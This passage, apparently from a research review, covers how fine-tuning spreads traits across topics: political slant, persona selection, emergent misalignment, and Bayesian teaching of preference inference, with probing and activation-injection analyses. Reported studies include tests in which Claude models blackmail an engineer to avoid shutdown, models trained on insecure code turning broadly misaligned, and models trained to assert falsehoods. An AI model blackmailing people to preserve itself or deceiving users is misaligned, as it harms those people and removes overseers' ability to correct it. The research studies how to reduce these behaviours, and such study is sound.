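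For comparison, the experimenters gave the original GPT-4.1 five of the training examples in its prompt, a method called few-shot prompting. On economics questions, this moved the answers nearly as far as fine-tuning did. On other subjects it generally moved them in the same direction but less far, and the right-leaning examples had little effect. Graham and colleagues conclude that prompting can preview, with little compute, the direction of a shift that fine-tuning then amplifies. The comparison is uneven, though, because the prompt contained five examples and fine-tuning used all 200 four times.

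The matching direction suggests that GPT-4.1 already associated economic views with views on crime, as one would expect after training on text by people who tend to hold them together. Fine-tuning did not have to supply an argument from one to the other. It also shifted some answers that no argument could connect to economic views. When asked which way to turn at a fork or stir a pot, the right-trained models chose options such as "right", "clockwise" and "starboard" about 54% of the time, up from 47%, while the left-trained models did so about 41%.

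Opposite answers to the same questions also had effects of nearly equal size, which suggests that the model was not weighing the arguments. If it had been, it would probably have found one side more convincing and moved further towards it. Similarly, Wu and colleagues could instil either "capable" or "incapable" using the same example of a late bus.

### Training on cases and training on advice

Developers would like good conduct to spread as easily as political slant does. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to achieve this at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The tests put Claude in fictional situations where it could pursue an assigned goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

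Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 cases similar to the test, in which the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave. This reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also discussed the ethics of the choice, misconduct fell to about 3%, and a larger dataset of this kind brought it to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations.

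Training on a different dataset generalized better. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the assistant itself is never tempted. This dataset had only 3 million tokens, compared with 85 million in the largest set of test-like cases, but it also reduced misconduct to about 1%, and the resulting model did better on the audit. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that rewriting, misconduct was 19%.

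Kutasov and colleagues infer that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrating the behaviour alone. Teaching principles comes closer than any other training on implied beliefs to giving a model grounds for a conclusion. But the loss rewards a model for reproducing the reasons in its data whether they are good or bad. Training another model on equally fluent but poor reasons would show whether the quality of the argument matters. If the poor reasons generalized just as widely, the model would be learning a style of moral reasoning without judging whether it is sound.

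Other results from the same work suggest that the training was changing a character. Training on documents about the constitution together with stories of admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Misconduct was more common when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude. Models trained on the constitution answered "what do you think" differently from questions about what Claude thinks, so they could report Claude's views without fully adopting them.

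Fine-tuning on the same answers can teach models different values. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models first trained on documents describing different principles, then received the same alignment fine-tuning. The earlier documents led them to generalise differently from it.

### A change of belief or a change of character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, build on the view that a language model simulates many agents. In their account, training after pre-training selects and refines one of these agents, a character called the Assistant. They predict the effect of training on answer y to prompt x by asking what sort of character would say y in response to x. For example, training a model to use archaic names for birds also led it to give the number of US states as 38, as someone in the nineteenth century might.

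This account can be written as Bayes' rule applied to the speaker. For two possible characters A and B,

odds of A over B after training = odds before × p(y₁ | x₁, A)/p(y₁ | x₁, B) × … × p(yₙ | xₙ, A)/p(yₙ | xₙ, B)

Suppose each economics answer is 1.1 times as likely to come from a conservative assistant as from a neutral one. Five answers then multiply the odds that the assistant is conservative by 1.6, and 200 multiply them by about 190 million. These numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that gradient steps perform this calculation, but it would explain why training on slightly slanted answers has a large effect and why five examples in a prompt have a smaller one. On this account, the trained model expresses conservative views on crime because the economics answers are evidence that the speaker is conservative, not because they are evidence about crime policy.

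Experiments on emergent misalignment provide causal evidence for the persona account. In emergent misalignment, training on narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a set of directions in a model's activations that existed before fine-tuning. Removing them during training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers.

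The political results also fit a model taking on a character better than a single shift in ideology. When Graham and colleagues trained a model on a snobbish appreciation of classical music, its answers moved to the right on transgender people and to the left on the environment, a mix of views that a certain kind of professor might hold. Their right-leaning economics model also gave more extreme answers than the original model to prompts that probed for hard-left views, scoring 0.31 out of 1 compared with 0.11. Graham and colleagues write in their poster that the mechanism remains unknown.

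The persona account has gaps. It does not predict how coherent the new character will be, as *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out. *Story Imprinting* (2026) found that assistants also absorb traits from third-person stories about human characters who resemble them, although such stories are not direct evidence about the Assistant. Similarly, when Wu and colleagues presented the same reactions as the thoughts of someone called Sam, the models' own answers still shifted 75 to 81% as much. Sam feeling worthless is no reason for anyone else to feel worthless, so resemblance probably explains this shift better than inference does.

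How far a trait spreads also depends on which part of the network changes. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained models to give unsafe medical advice and measured unsafe advice on other subjects. Where training reached every layer, one rate predicted the other by roughly the same formula across model families:

Φ⁻¹(rate on the new subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained subject)

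Here Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For do-it-yourself advice, training only the first three layers gave a slope β of 0.63, while training only the last three gave 0.37. The data were the same in both cases, so the breadth of a shift doesn't reliably show whether the model had good reason for it.

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) come closest to separating belief from character. They fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on false versions of 12 facts from recent news, using two sets of questions and answers for each. One set came from a model told to assert the false fact and never admit that it was false. The other described a world in which the fact was true, along with its consequences. All the trained models stated the false facts, but a probe showed that some still represented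 the true version as more likely.

Those models were the most misaligned on unrelated questions. Among models trained on plain assertions, the correlation between surviving belief in the truth and misalignment was 0.96, with a fact about Pluto as the one exception. The coherent story was no better supported than the plain assertion, but it changed the belief more effectively, usually leaving the model representing the false version as true. It also caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Apparently, when the answers do not change what the model believes, they can instead teach it to be a character who says false things. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested few facts and did not change the surviving belief directly, so the correlation does not prove that the surviving belief caused the misalignment.

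## Teaching a model to update by imitating a Bayesian reasoner

The late bus in Wu and colleagues' training data gave no reason to prefer one reply to another. Fine-tuning can also use answers that depend on evidence in the prompt. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026) built training data of this kind in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, and their results are the strongest behavioural evidence that supervised fine-tuning can teach a model to update. They taught models to weigh evidence in a prompt, which is a different skill from keeping stored facts consistent.

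### The flight task

The model plays a flight-booking assistant that has to learn a simulated user's preferences from their choices. In each of five rounds, it sees the departure time, duration, number of stops and price of three flights, and recommends one. The user then says which flight they prefer. The user never describes their preferences, which stay the same throughout.

Each user has four weights, one per feature, and each weight is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. A price weight of −1 means a strong preference for cheap flights, and 0 means that price doesn't matter. The user picks the flight with the highest score:

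score = w₁ × departure time + w₂ × duration + w₃ × stops + w₄ × price

where every feature runs from 0 to 1. Five possible values for each of four weights make 625 combinations. Qiu and colleagues left out the user who cares about nothing, so there are 624 users. After each round they tested the assistant on 100 new sets of three flights and gave it no feedback on these. Guessing would score 33%.

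With only 624 possible users, a program can apply Bayes' rule exactly. This program, the Bayesian Assistant, starts by treating all users as equally likely, updates after every choice, and recommends the flight that scores highest under its average estimate of the weights. It was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five.

Language models did much worse without training. Gemma 2, with nine billion parameters, scored 37% after the first round and 37% after the fifth. The best of the eight models, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, went from 45% to 58%, while human volunteers in the same role went from 39% to 47%. Asking Gemma to reason step by step barely helped, and neither did extending the conversation to 30 rounds. (All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the study did not include any that had been trained to reason at length.)

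Some of Gemma's errors came from failing to turn known preferences into a choice, rather than from failing to update. When the experimenters wrote the Bayesian Assistant's conclusions about the user into the prompt, Gemma still recommended the right flight only 38% of the time. Higher accuracy after training could therefore come from better scoring of flights as well as from better inference about the user.

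### One update, step by step

Suppose the five possible preferences about price are equally likely, and the user picks the cheaper of two flights that differ only in price. A user who likes cheap flights would certainly make this choice, a user who likes expensive flights would never make it, and an indifferent user would make it half the time.

| Price preference | Before | Chance of picking the cheaper flight | Product | After |
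|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly prefers cheap (−1) | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Prefers cheap (−0.5) | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Indifferent (0) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Prefers expensive (0.5) | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strongly prefers expensive (1) | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 0.5, and dividing each by 0.5 gives the last column. The average weight has moved from 0 to −0.6, so the assistant will now recommend the cheaper of two similar flights. A second choice of the same kind would lower the probability of indifference from 0.2 to about 0.11. But no number of such choices could show whether the preference is strong or mild. The assistant can learn that only if the user gives something up, for example by accepting a much longer flight to save money.

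The Bayesian Assistant does this for all four weights at once and uses a coarser rule. A set of preferences gets a likelihood of 1 if it agrees with the user's choice and 0 if it does not. If indifference counts as agreement, the three surviving preferences in the table would each end up with a probability of one third.

### Two teachers

Qiu and colleagues generated ten conversations for each user, 6,240 in all, and fine-tuned three models on them. They made two versions of the data with different assistant recommendations. In oracle teaching, the assistant always recommends the flight the user goes on to choose. In Bayesian teaching, it recommends whatever the Bayesian Assistant would, which is often wrong, especially in the early rounds. The loss covered only the assistant's recommendations, each predicted from the conversation up to that point.

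The table shows accuracy after the first and fifth rounds.

| Model | Untrained | Oracle teaching | Bayesian teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) | 37% → 37% | 50% → 61% | 57% → 76% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 36% → 38% | 48% → 62% | 57% → 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 37% → 37% | 43% → 53% | 55% → 68% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% → 81% | | |

Both kinds of training taught the models to improve as they saw more choices, and Bayesian teaching worked better in all three models. The improvement from the first round to the fifth is the more informative result, because a model that had only become better at scoring flights, or had only learned which flights are popular, should not get better as a conversation goes on.

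This training used far more data than a single-fact edit, but hardly more gradient steps. One pass through 6,240 conversations in batches of 128 takes about 49 steps, compared with the 40 that Hase and colleagues used for one fact. Each step averaged over 128 conversations, which contained up to 640 recommendations in total. The model could lower the loss across so many users by taking account of each user's earlier choices, but not by repeating one answer. The experimenters also trained every weight in the model, but this wasn't essential, since Gemma reached 70% with LoRA. One-fact edits are probably limited more by the lack of such varied examples than by the number of steps.

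The test conversations used new flights but the same 624 kinds of user as the training data. A model could therefore do well on the flight tests by recognising kinds of user it had met in training, so only the tests on other tasks can show whether it learned anything more general.

### Why a wrong guess can teach more than the right answer

The Bayesian teacher does better than the oracle, even though it is wrong about 40% of the time and the oracle is never wrong. This is probably because the oracle's answers depend on information the student cannot see. In the first round, the user has not yet chosen anything, so no assistant could work out the oracle's answer. In later rounds, the oracle's answer depends only partly on what the user's choices have revealed.

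Suppose the user's choices so far give three new flights a 50%, 30% and 20% chance of being the one they want. In ten conversations like this, the oracle would recommend the first flight about five times, the second about three times and the third about twice. A Bayesian teacher that recommends the most likely flight would pick the first one all ten times. Its answer depends only on evidence that the student also has, so the student can learn a rule for getting from that evidence to the answer.

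In principle, a model could learn the same thing from the oracle. The training loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each answer occurs, here 50%, 30% and 20%, and a Bayesian would predict the same probabilities. *Everything Is Prediction* describes ordinary next-token training as learning to estimate Bayesian predictions. But few conversations have the same history, so the student gets one draw from each of thousands of different situations and has to estimate the frequencies from those. *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) also describes single draws from a probabilistic model as noisier training data than the model's posterior.

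Qiu and colleagues tested two other explanations on Gemma. One was that mistakes of any kind stop a model from fitting its training data too closely. To test this, they replaced 40% of the oracle's recommendations, roughly the Bayesian Assistant's error rate, with random wrong ones. The resulting model reached 45% after five rounds, compared with 61% for the model trained on the ordinary oracle data. The Bayesian Assistant's mistakes are useful because they follow from the evidence.

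The other explanation was that the Bayesian Assistant happened to start from the right assumption, since all 624 users were equally common. To check this, the researchers trained Gemma on two more versions of the assistant, one that started from Gemma's own expectations about travellers and one that started from the reverse. Final accuracy was 71% and 66% respectively, compared with 76% for the original. A good starting assumption helps, but a model can still learn to update by imitating an assistant with mistaken expectations, provided the assistant updates them properly.

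A later experiment also suggests that labels should be easy to predict from what the student sees. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate programs that work out the contents of hidden logic circuits by testing them. A student of an approximate Bayesian program solved 92% of the puzzles, while a student of an exact one solved 64%. Both programs solved all of them. The exact program often had several equally good tests available, and Li and colleagues suspect that the way it chose between them made its behaviour harder to predict. They trained each student only once, so some of the difference may be chance.

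Qiu and colleagues report that training on more conversations brought no significant improvement, which fits this account less well. They do not say which kind of teaching they tested this with. If the result holds for oracle teaching, label noise cannot be the full explanation, because more data should average it out.

They had also expected that imitating the Bayesian Assistant would teach a model to maintain uncertainty. But each training answer is a single flight and doesn't show whether the decision was close, so a model could learn to make the best guess without learning how confident to be in it. Zhang and colleagues addressed this in their own training data by using the whole posterior as the target. On every measure they report, this worked better than using only the posterior's average.

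### What the trained models could say about the user

If a model recommends flights well because it has inferred the user's preferences, its answers to direct questions about those preferences should also be accurate. Qiu and colleagues asked each model questions such as "on a scale of 1 to 5, what is my preference for price?" and recorded the probability it gave to each number. They treated these probabilities as the model's beliefs, used the Bayesian Assistant's scoring rule to pick flights based on them, and checked whether the picks matched the users' choices.

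For Gemma, recommendations calculated this way were right 48% of the time before training, 64% after oracle teaching and 72% after Bayesian teaching. Llama's results were very similar. The scoring rule was the same each time, so the improvement must come from better beliefs about the user, not better arithmetic. The models' stated beliefs also agreed more often with their own recommendations after Bayesian teaching, with Gemma's match rate rising from 46% to 81%.

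Qwen behaved differently. The accuracy of its own recommendations rose from 37% to 68%, but the accuracy of recommendations calculated from its stated beliefs stayed close to chance, at 34% before Bayesian teaching and 36% after. Either Qwen learned to use the evidence but couldn't report its conclusions, or the questions didn't elicit them.

Learning to state a belief did not fully carry over to acting on it either. In another variant, the experimenters trained Gemma only to name the preferences that the Bayesian Assistant considered most likely. When they used Gemma's stated preferences to calculate which flight to recommend, the result was right 79% of the time, nearly as often as the Bayesian Assistant. When Gemma chose flights itself, it was right only 55% of the time. Training on both preferences and recommendations raised the accuracy of Gemma's own choices to 78%.

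A good reasoner should also learn more from some choices than from others. Two flights that differ only in price reveal something definite about price, while flights that differ in every respect may reveal very little. Qiu and colleagues measured how informative a choice was by

gain = log(probability of the user's true preferences after the choice) − log(their probability before it)

In the price example, if the user strongly prefers cheap flights, the probability of the true preference doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, a gain of log 2, or about 0.69. If the user is indifferent, the gain is zero. Untrained Gemma did no better after informative choices than after uninformative ones. Both trained versions did better after informative choices, and the one trained with Bayesian teaching kept improving at levels of informativeness where the other had stopped. For the most informative choices, the models'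 stated beliefs improved less than the Bayesian Assistant's. The trained models approximate Bayes' rule but update too little on very clear evidence.

The order of the evidence should make no difference to a Bayesian reasoner, and the trained models did well on this test. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), who include two of the original researchers, retested the Gemma models in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*. After Bayesian teaching, the model made the same recommendation as the Bayesian Assistant in 84% of cases, compared with 69% after oracle teaching. Shuffling the first four rounds did not significantly change these rates. Individual answers could still have switched in both directions and cancelled out, so this doesn't show that each answer stayed the same. The team also used probes and interventions to look for the beliefs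 inside the models.

### Hotels, shopping and human travellers

Qiu and colleagues then gave the models tasks that were not in the training data. In the mildest change, they described flights with two to eight features, some of them new, such as the number of checked bags. Both kinds of training still helped a great deal, and Bayesian teaching helped more. As they added features, the Bayesian Assistant did worse, and the models fell only moderately further behind it.

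The hotel task had the same structure as the flight task, but its features were distance from the city centre, price, rating and amenities. The web shopping task was less similar. It used real products from 100 categories, with titles and long descriptions, and its users had goals such as finding a machine-washable shirt in size XL. Nobody could write down all the possible preferences, so there was no Bayesian Assistant to compare with. Instead, the experimenters trained models directly on shopping conversations to see how high a score was achievable. The table gives accuracy after five rounds.

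| Task and model | Untrained | Oracle teaching on flights | Bayesian teaching on flights | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, Gemma | 37% | 53% | 66% | 81% (Bayesian Assistant) |
| Hotels, Llama | 41% | 56% | 65% | 81% (Bayesian Assistant) |
| Hotels, Qwen | 36% | 48% | 59% | 81% (Bayesian Assistant) |
| Shopping, Gemma | 54% | 61% | 73% | 84% (trained on shopping) |
| Shopping, Llama | 59% | 63% | 70% | 82% (trained on shopping) |
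| Shopping, Qwen | 43% | 66% | 69% | 81% (trained on shopping) |

The shopping results are the most impressive, because a rule about weights between −1 and 1 does not apply directly to product descriptions. After one round, Gemma with Bayesian teaching scored 59% and untrained Gemma scored 46%. After five rounds, they scored 73% and 54%. Much of the advantage was therefore present after one round, but it grew from 13 to 19 points, so the training improved the use of both the first choice and later ones. For Qwen, the difference between the two teachers on this task was small enough to be chance.

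For a more realistic test, 500 people stated their preferences about flights and then made five choices each. Untrained models did well from the start, apparently because most people want cheap flights, but did not improve as they saw more choices. The trained models did improve. Those trained with Bayesian teaching consistently beat those trained with oracle teaching, but beat the untrained models in only some model families.

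People's choices matched their own stated preferences only about 60% of the time, so nobody could have predicted them very accurately. With these users, the models that had imitated the Bayesian Assistant did better than the Assistant. Its rule gives a likelihood of zero to any preferences that disagree with a choice, so one careless choice permanently rules out the user's true preferences. Gemma, which had copied the rule imperfectly, tolerated inconsistent choices better, and it also did better than the Bayesian Assistant with simulated users who made mistakes 10 to 60% of the time. A Bayesian program that allowed for mistakes would be a fairer comparison. Still, the result shows that agreeing closely with this teacher doesn't always mean reasoning well.

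### How general the skill is

Van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026), who co-wrote the study, claim in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* that the new skills "were not task-specific" and suggest that language models can internalise the core principles of Bayesian inference. The skills were not specific to flights, but in every task in the study, the model has to infer what a user likes from what the user chooses. The wording is also much the same, since each conversation opens with a request for help from someone with fixed preferences that the assistant must figure out. Zhang and colleagues more cautiously describe the result as transfer to "structurally similar" recommendation tasks.

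If the models had learned Bayes' rule in general, training on the flight task should also help with problems where the evidence is not a choice and the hidden quantity is not a preference, such as interpreting a medical test result. Qiu and colleagues did not test any such problems, and two later studies with other training data give reasons to doubt that the training would help.

Li and colleagues tested transfer between less similar problems. Their three tasks were the logic circuits, recommending a film after asking a user to compare others, and guessing a secret word from feedback on each letter. The student had to choose what to ask as well as draw conclusions from the answers. They trained the student on two of the tasks and tested it on the third.

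| Task left out of training | Untrained | Trained on the other two tasks | Trained on the task itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits solved | 0% | 0% | 92% |
| Words guessed within three attempts | 9.2% | 7.5% | 91.7% |
| Best film recommended | 2.2% | 2.8% | 34.5% |

The model learned each task it trained on but did not improve on the one it had not seen. On circuits, it asked less informative questions than before. This does not contradict the results on hotels and shopping, because the model that failed at films had trained only on circuits and words, neither of which involves a user's preferences. The test was also harder, since each task had new rules and a new kind of final answer. Two training tasks may be too few for a model to learn what they share.

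Zhang and colleagues used a much wider range of problems. They generated over 10,000 scenarios about sports, healthcare and other subjects, such as estimating an athlete's skill from a few match results, and used probabilistic programs to calculate the posterior for each question. Fine-tuning on these posteriors improved a Llama model's estimates on new kinds of scenarios, and a version trained only on sports also improved on healthcare. Yet on the preference problems from Qiu and colleagues, the model's accuracy rose only from 37.8% to 39.3%.

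On those problems, the model mostly stopped being confidently wrong, but it didn't get much better at working out what users wanted. Its average loss on the correct answer fell from 2.91 to 1.25. Giving each of the three options an equal chance would score about 1.10.

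## Whether the Bayes-trained model computes with beliefs inside

A model could recommend the right flights without representing the user's preferences, for example by favouring whichever flight most resembles the ones the user chose before. Tsvilodub and colleagues examined the internals of the models that Qiu and colleagues had trained on the flight task, mainly the nine-billion-parameter Gemma. They compared the original model with the one trained to imitate the Bayesian Assistant (the Bayes-trained model) and the one trained on users' true choices (the oracle-trained model).

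A Bayesian reasoner forms a belief about the user's preferences, then recommends the flight with the highest expected utility. This is the flight's average score over all the preferences the user might have:

EU(flight) = Σ P(preferences) × score(flight, preferences)

Tsvilodub and colleagues set four increasingly demanding requirements for saying that a model computes with internal beliefs. The model must act as a Bayesian would, represent the right beliefs, act on those beliefs, and turn them into choices according to expected utility.

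### Acting like a Bayesian

Shuffling the evidence had not significantly changed how often the models agreed with the Assistant (84% for the Bayes-trained model and 69% for the oracle-trained one). The researchers also made the evidence unreliable by replacing some of the user's choices with random ones. Replacing one choice made no significant difference either, but replacing three made both models agree with the Assistant less often. The researchers had expected this, because that much noise leaves the Assistant itself uncertain. Its recommendations then match the user's true preference only 42% of the time, down from 81%.

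The Bayes-trained model's mistakes were more often near misses than the oracle-trained model's. When it disagreed with the Assistant, it gave the Assistant's second and last choices average probabilities of 52% and 17%, compared with 48% and 26% for the oracle-trained model. Its uncertainty also matched the Assistant's more closely. The correlation between how widely the model and the Assistant spread their probabilities was 0.61, compared with 0.30 for the oracle-trained model.

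Both models were overconfident, however. To compare confidence, the researchers converted the Assistant's expected utilities into probabilities:

P(flight j) = exp(β × EUⱼ) / Σ exp(β × EUₖ)

A larger β puts more of the probability on the best flight. With β at 1, the Assistant gave its first choice an average probability of 46%, while the Bayes-trained model gave its own first choice 74%. The models fitted best with β at about 4, probably because the training examples did not show how close each decision was.

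### Reading beliefs from the activations

For each of the four flight features, Tsvilodub and colleagues trained linear probes, which use only weighted sums of a model's activations. The probes had to predict the probabilities that the Assistant assigned to the five possible preferences. The measure of error was

divergence = Σ p(v) × log[p(v) / q(v)]

where p(v) is the Assistant's probability for preference v and q(v) is the probe's. A perfect match scores 0, and giving all five preferences equal probability scores between 0.62 and 0.77, depending on the feature.

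Up to about layer 15 of Gemma's 42 layers, the probes did no better than equal probabilities. Between layers 17 and 25, the divergence for the belief after four choices fell to about 0.25 in the Bayes-trained model and 0.40 in the oracle-trained one, but stayed close to the score for equal probabilities in the original model. All three models were given the same conversations, so if the probes themselves had computed the preferences from traces of the text, they should have succeeded with the original model too. The training therefore probably produced these beliefs.

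Other probes were used to predict the Assistant's next recommendation. Just before the model wrote its answer, they matched the Assistant's choice 87% of the time in the Bayes-trained model, 71% in the oracle-trained model and 37% in the original. Earlier, when the user announced the fourth choice, they did no better than chance, as expected, because the next three flights had not yet appeared.

With noisy evidence, the decoded beliefs were much too confident. When three choices were random, the divergence for the Bayes-trained model was 0.58, but fell to 0.06 after the researchers flattened the decoded probabilities. They suspect that the probes, which were trained on conversations without noise, caused the overconfidence. The model itself might also be overconfident about preferences, as it is about flights.

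Linear probes can also miss information. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that a model's beliefs in a toy task lay along smooth, curved surfaces in its activations, which a linear probe may capture only partly. So the 0.25 may understate how close Gemma's beliefs are to the Assistant's.

Puzzlingly, the model's choices were not closer to the Assistant's in conversations where the probes read the belief more accurately. The model may not use the belief, or its errors in choosing may mostly have other causes, such as several flights having nearly the same expected utility.

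### Why a readable belief may not be a used one

A network's activations can contain information that has no effect on its output. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense was useless for this task because it never varied. Probes could still identify the tense of new sentences about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probes did no better on networks whose training data had included other tenses. Much of the information came from the ready-made word representations the networks started with.

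A better test is to remove the information and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this with BERT, an early language model, in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They found that how well a probe could read a property did not predict how much the model depended on it.

The same problem arises in the Gemma model that Tsvilodub and colleagues studied. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a probe that reads whether the model treats a statement as true. They split Gemma's activations into 16,384 components. They ranked these once by how closely they matched what the probe reads, and once by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only about 12% of the top components were on both lists. Removing components that were on both lists changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same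 number from the probe's list alone changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

### Injecting a belief

To find out whether Gemma uses its estimate of the user's preferences, Tsvilodub and colleagues changed the estimate. To make the model believe that a user likes short flights, for example, they took the 500 training conversations that gave the strongest support for such a belief and averaged the model's activations over them. They then blended this average, v, into the activations h of a new conversation:

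h′ = 0.5 × h + 0.5 × v

They did this in eight consecutive layers, at the word announcing the user's fourth choice and at the next 32 tokens. They used the same procedure to create eight injected beliefs, one for each direction of each feature.

To find the correct answer for each of the 624 test cases, they gave the Assistant the corresponding belief and checked whether its recommendation changed. It changed in 31 to 38% of cases. In those cases, the edited model should switch to the same flight as the Assistant, and in the rest it should keep its answer. The score is the average of the success rates on the two groups, so a model that ignores the injection gets 50%.

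The Bayes-trained model scored 77%, with scores between 76 and 81% for each of the eight beliefs. Injecting random numbers of the same overall size barely changed its answers. The oracle-trained model scored 52% (or 54% when averaged from its per-belief scores), close to the score expected if the injection had no effect.

When the Assistant switched to a new flight, the Bayes-trained model sometimes kept its old answer. It changed its recommendation in 88% of the cases with the largest changes of belief, but in only 66% of those with the smallest. When it did change, it chose the correct flight 83 to 85% of the time, regardless of the size of the change of belief. The injection worked in the middle layers, where the belief first becomes readable, but not in the upper layers, where probes can still read it. Perhaps the part of the network that produces the answer has already received the information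 it uses by then.

This is the best evidence that the model acts on what it has inferred about the user, but the intervention was very broad. In a preliminary test, changing only four tokens after the user's choice instead of 32 reduced the score from 83% to 60%. The researchers conclude that the belief is spread over many tokens and layers. But blending in half of an average state at so many places also changes other things. Conversations with users who like short flights share features besides the model's resulting belief, such as a record of the user choosing short flights. If the injection carried that record too, the model might have responded to new evidence instead of a new belief.

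Artificial activations can also make a network behave in ways it normally wouldn't. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. If all of a network's natural states lie within a circle of radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) can both be natural. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. The paper shows that such states can activate pathways the network does not otherwise use, and that the resulting behaviour can appear to confirm the experimenter's hypothesis. Blending two states is less disruptive than swapping their parts, but if beliefs lie on a curved surface, a point halfway between two of them may still lie off that surface.

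The oracle-trained model's failure is also hard to interpret because the researchers chose the layers, tokens and injection strength to suit the Bayes-trained model. The oracle-trained model may use its beliefs in a way that these settings do not reach. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, make the same point about their own negative result. In a 20-billion-parameter model moving through a small grid world, nudging the activations towards a chosen move produced that move 3.6% of the time, no more often than a random nudge did. Replacing the activations at all of the last 12 tokens of the model's reasoning redirected it in up to 21% of cases. They conclude only that the edits they tried did not control the action reliably.

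### One update at a time or all at once

Bayes' rule can take in several observations in two ways. A reasoner can update after each choice cᵢ, so that yesterday's posterior becomes today's starting point:

P(preferences | first i choices) ∝ P(cᵢ | preferences) × P(preferences | first i − 1 choices)

The reasoner can also wait and combine everything at the end:

P(preferences | all n choices) ∝ P(c₁ | preferences) × … × P(cₙ | preferences) × P(preferences)

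Both methods give the same answers, but the first needs a running belief and the second needs access to all the evidence. Tsvilodub and colleagues tried to tell which method the Bayes-trained model resembles by blocking some of its attention, the mechanism through which a transformer draws on earlier text. One block let each recommendation draw only on the feedback just before it, which should be enough for a model that keeps a running belief. The other cut connections between the earlier rounds but let the last recommendation draw on all of them.

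Agreement with the Assistant fell from 84% to 56% when the model could draw only on the latest feedback, and to 68% when it could draw on all the rounds directly. Blocking the same number of tokens at random reduced agreement to between 28 and 38%, about chance. The model therefore seems closer to the all-at-once method, although neither description fits well. The difference between the two blocks was smaller in Llama and Qwen. The models had also never trained with blocked attention, which may explain some of the drop.

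The design of transformers makes the all-at-once result plausible, because attention handles earlier tokens in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations*, trained small transformers on sequences from a source with three hidden states. The attention layer began with the average belief and added a separate correction for each earlier token:

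belief ≈ P(state) + Σ [P(state | token s) − P(state)]

This is only an approximation, since Bayes' rule multiplies the contributions of the evidence, but the next part of the network brought the result close to the exact answer. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) supports the other view. Its small transformers still tracked the exact posterior on sequences longer than those in training, with an error that grew only gradually, which the paper interprets as a sign of a step-by-step method.

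If the Bayes-trained Gemma combines the evidence all at once, it has no old belief to revise. It would work out the user's preferences afresh from the conversation, much as Niu's transformers with a memory worked out which city Mira's employer was in. This would still be good updating by the Bayesian standard, because that standard concerns only which beliefs result from the evidence.

### Swapped beliefs and an exact calculator

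The Bayes-trained model might do better than the oracle-trained model because its beliefs are better or because it uses them better. To separate these explanations, Tsvilodub and colleagues injected each model's beliefs into the other. The oracle-trained model's score rose from 52% to 61% with the Bayes-trained model's beliefs, and the Bayes-trained model's score fell from 77% to 61% with the oracle-trained model's beliefs.

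The results suggest that the training improved both the model's beliefs and its use of them. If only the quality of the beliefs mattered, the oracle-trained model should have reached 77%, and if only their use mattered, the Bayes-trained model's score should not have fallen. Both scores could also be lower because the models store beliefs in slightly different formats and each uses the other's less well. The formats are probably similar, since the models started from the same weights, but the experiment doesn't rule out a mismatch.

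The other test bypasses the model's decision. The researchers used a probe to read the belief after four choices, took the average preference for each feature, and put these averages into the Assistant's exact scoring rule. For example, with an average price weight of −0.6, a flight halfway up the price scale loses 0.3 points. If this method chooses better flights than the model does, the model contains information about preferences that it doesn't fully use in its decisions.

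For the Bayes-trained Gemma, the calculator agreed with the Assistant 86% of the time, only 2 percentage points more than the model alone did. For the oracle-trained Gemma, the calculator agreed 78% of the time, 9 points more than the model alone. The oracle-trained model therefore contains information about the user that it does not fully use. The table also shows results for the two other base models.

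| Base model | Calculator with the Bayes-trained model's beliefs (gain over the model) | Calculator with the oracle-trained model's beliefs (gain over the model) | Effect of injecting beliefs into the Bayes-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
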